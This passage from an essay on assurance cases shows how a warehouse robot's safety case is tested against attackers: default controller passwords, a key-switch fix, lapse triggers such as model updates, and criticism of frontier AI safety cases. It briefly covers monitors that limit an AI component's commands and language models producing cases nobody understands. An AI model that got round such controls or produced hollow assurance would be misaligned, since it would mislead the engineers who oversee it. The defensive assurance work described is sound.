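Suppose the robot arrives with a password on the controller's maintenance port. The inspection confirms that nobody can change a setting without the password, and the robot has driven for two years without hitting anyone. The attack testers then download the manual, find the manufacturer's default password in it and log in through the warehouse network. They can now raise the braking setting, so the settings subclaim is false and the top claim fails.

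This weakness has occurred in real warehouse robots. According to *PSA-007*, a notice from the mobile robot maker MiR, units shipped before June 2020 had default passwords for their safety controllers. An attacker on the robot's internal network could use them to disable the emergency stop. *CVE-2020-10276*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, adds that navigation would continue to work, so the change would be hard to notice before an accident. Two years of normal driving therefore provide almost no evidence for this subclaim.

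MiR responded by giving each new robot a unique password, printed on paper supplied with the robot. That stops an attacker who has only the manual, but it isn't enough against the attacker in this case, who can watch the warehouse network and might persuade a staff member to photograph the paper.

The engineers instead fit a key switch that physically disconnects the circuit for writing settings. The attacker can still log in and read the settings, but can't change them. At Petro Rabigh a similar key had been left in the position that permits reprogramming, so the engineers add hardware that keeps the brake closed while the key is set to allow changes. A robot left this way can't move, so staff will soon notice. If a technician enters too high a braking strength by mistake, the program's limit described earlier rejects it.

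The testers then repeat the attack on the new design. The subclaim now holds against the stated attacker, though a copied key would defeat it. The warehouse accepts that risk for the two technicians and keeps a record of who has used the key.

### What the case leaves out

The case doesn't cover theft or misdelivery. The top claim would still be true if an attacker had the robot carry every crate in the building to a van outside. The claim also excludes the solvent drum beside the battery chargers, a robot that blocks a fire exit, and a robot that slowly crushes someone against a wall.

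To cover theft and misdelivery, the engineers would need a second top claim, for example that the robot moves only the goods that an authorised person has asked for, and only to the destination that person chose. Its subclaims would have to show that:

- the robot accepts only missions with a valid signature from someone entitled to give them;
- the permissions in each mission match what that person meant;
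- the robot identifies its load and its position correctly;
- no other software can approve a delivery.

The second claim would also require the case to consider a different attacker. A thief has more reason to bribe a dispatcher than to tamper with a brake, so the case could no longer exclude dishonest staff with signing authority. The existing evidence would help little, because the braking tests don't involve destinations.

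### When the case lapses

The case lapses when an event casts doubt on any of its assumptions or evidence. The robot may still be safe, but the warehouse can't rely on the case until someone has checked.

| Event | What to check | Who must act | What the robot may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool for the agent | Whether the tool can move the robot or change the building | The warehouse's safety engineer, before anyone connects the tool | Work without the tool |
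| Model update | Whether the update changes anything except the agent's computer | The safety engineer, before installation | Work with the old model |
| Changed network | Whether there is a new route to the controller, sensors or motors | The network manager reports the change, and the security engineer repeats the attack tests | Work on the old network |
| Discovered weakness | Which subclaims it affects | The security engineer decides the same day, the manufacturer supplies a fix and an assessor checks it | Work only in a fenced area without people, or stay parked clear of exits |

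People plan the first three events, so they can complete the checks before the change takes effect. If someone makes the change before completing the checks, the warehouse should treat it as a discovered weakness.

As with recertification, a model update needs little work, but a new tool can matter more than it seems to. For example, a tool that opens the barriers between the aisles has no connection to the brake, but it would invalidate the assumption that nobody can step out just in front of the robot.

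If a newly discovered weakness may have let an attacker disable the controller, ordering the robot to drive slowly isn't a safe compromise, because nothing can be relied on to enforce the lower speed. But not every weakness requires a fence. The flaw that SICK disclosed leads to a safe stop, so it affects the subclaim about false stops but not the one about readings. The robot could keep working while technicians apply the recommended mitigation, as long as supervisors know to expect extra stops.

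The warehouse also has to name a person on each shift who may park the whole fleet without asking a manager. Only the safety engineer may return the robots to normal work, once the checks are complete. The case should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if none of these events has happened, because attackers improve even when the robot doesn't change. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the usual process for justifying safety may be too slow to keep up.

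### The objection from confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case generally want the system to pass, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork that does little for safety. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this problem.

Listing defeaters doesn't necessarily help. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors include many minor doubts and leave out serious ones to make the case look robust. AI tools may make this worse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but a language model can now produce a coherent case that nobody understands.

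The usual reply is to make arguing against the assurance case part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, calls for a systematic search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes doing this with counterclaims and counter-cases. For the robot, a second team would write the best case it could that the robot *will* hit someone. The McMaster group requires a claim such as "we have found all the hazards" to be paired with a second claim that independent experts looked for more and found none.

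This works only if the second team gains nothing from approval. Even then, its failure to find a problem is limited evidence, just as a failed attack is.

Barrett and colleagues add a test of whether the person who makes the decision can explain the case, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it. The warehouse manager might have to predict what the robot will do if someone cuts the network cable during a delivery. This seems a good way to expose a case that nobody has understood, but the researchers haven't yet tried their tests on anyone.

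### The objection that AI cases borrow only the form

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, direct a different criticism at safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.
2. In those industries, a safety case reflects risk management from the start of development until the system goes out of use.
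3. Most frontier AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy.
4. If AI developers don't adopt the methods behind a safety case, the record of other industries gives them no reason to use one.

The paper compares this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. In one published AI case, it found a claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, supported directly by evidence with no argument in between. The danger, which it calls "paper safety", is that a case simply confirms a decision.

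Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Feakins and colleagues, goes further and argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and they recommend improving safety cases rather than abandoning them.

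Much of the robot's case depends on design decisions that address particular hazards, such as the key switch and the spring brake. The criticism would apply if the case relied only on testers' failure to make the robot hit anyone. Hazard analysis can also improve a learned model. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommended doses of a drug for patients with sepsis. It proposed a sudden, potentially dangerous change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers had identified such changes as a hazard, so they retrained the model with a penalty for them, and the figure fell to 8%.

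Barrett and colleagues saw a similar effect when a team of four spent 12 weeks writing an assurance case for an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. The team couldn't make a convincing case for general deployment, so it narrowed the agent's use, added controls and changed the decision under review to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. This was a role-playing exercise, so it shows that writing a case can change a plan but not that it prevents accidents.

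The BIG argument is a broader reply to the complaint about borrowed form. It links four arguments, which cover ethics, the whole system, any single-purpose model and any general-purpose model. The ethical argument includes who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The system argument covers equipment, surroundings and people, so engineers can address a weakness in the model elsewhere in the system. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor limits the commands that an AI component can send to a drone's propellers, which may reduce what engineers need to prove about the component. The robot's case goes further by requiring nothing of its agent.

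The whole-system approach answers the objection better than more tests of a model would, because it starts from the hazards in a particular place. The paper calls for closer integration of safety and security, but none of the four arguments is mainly about attackers, so a robot maker who used the approach would still need a method like that of Bloomfield and colleagues. Habli helped write both the critique and the BIG argument, so the agreement between them isn't independent support.

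Habli and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection, that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries adopted them largely because they seemed sensible. The paper calls for case studies on real AI systems, which could at least record how often writing a safety case exposes a fault like the default password.
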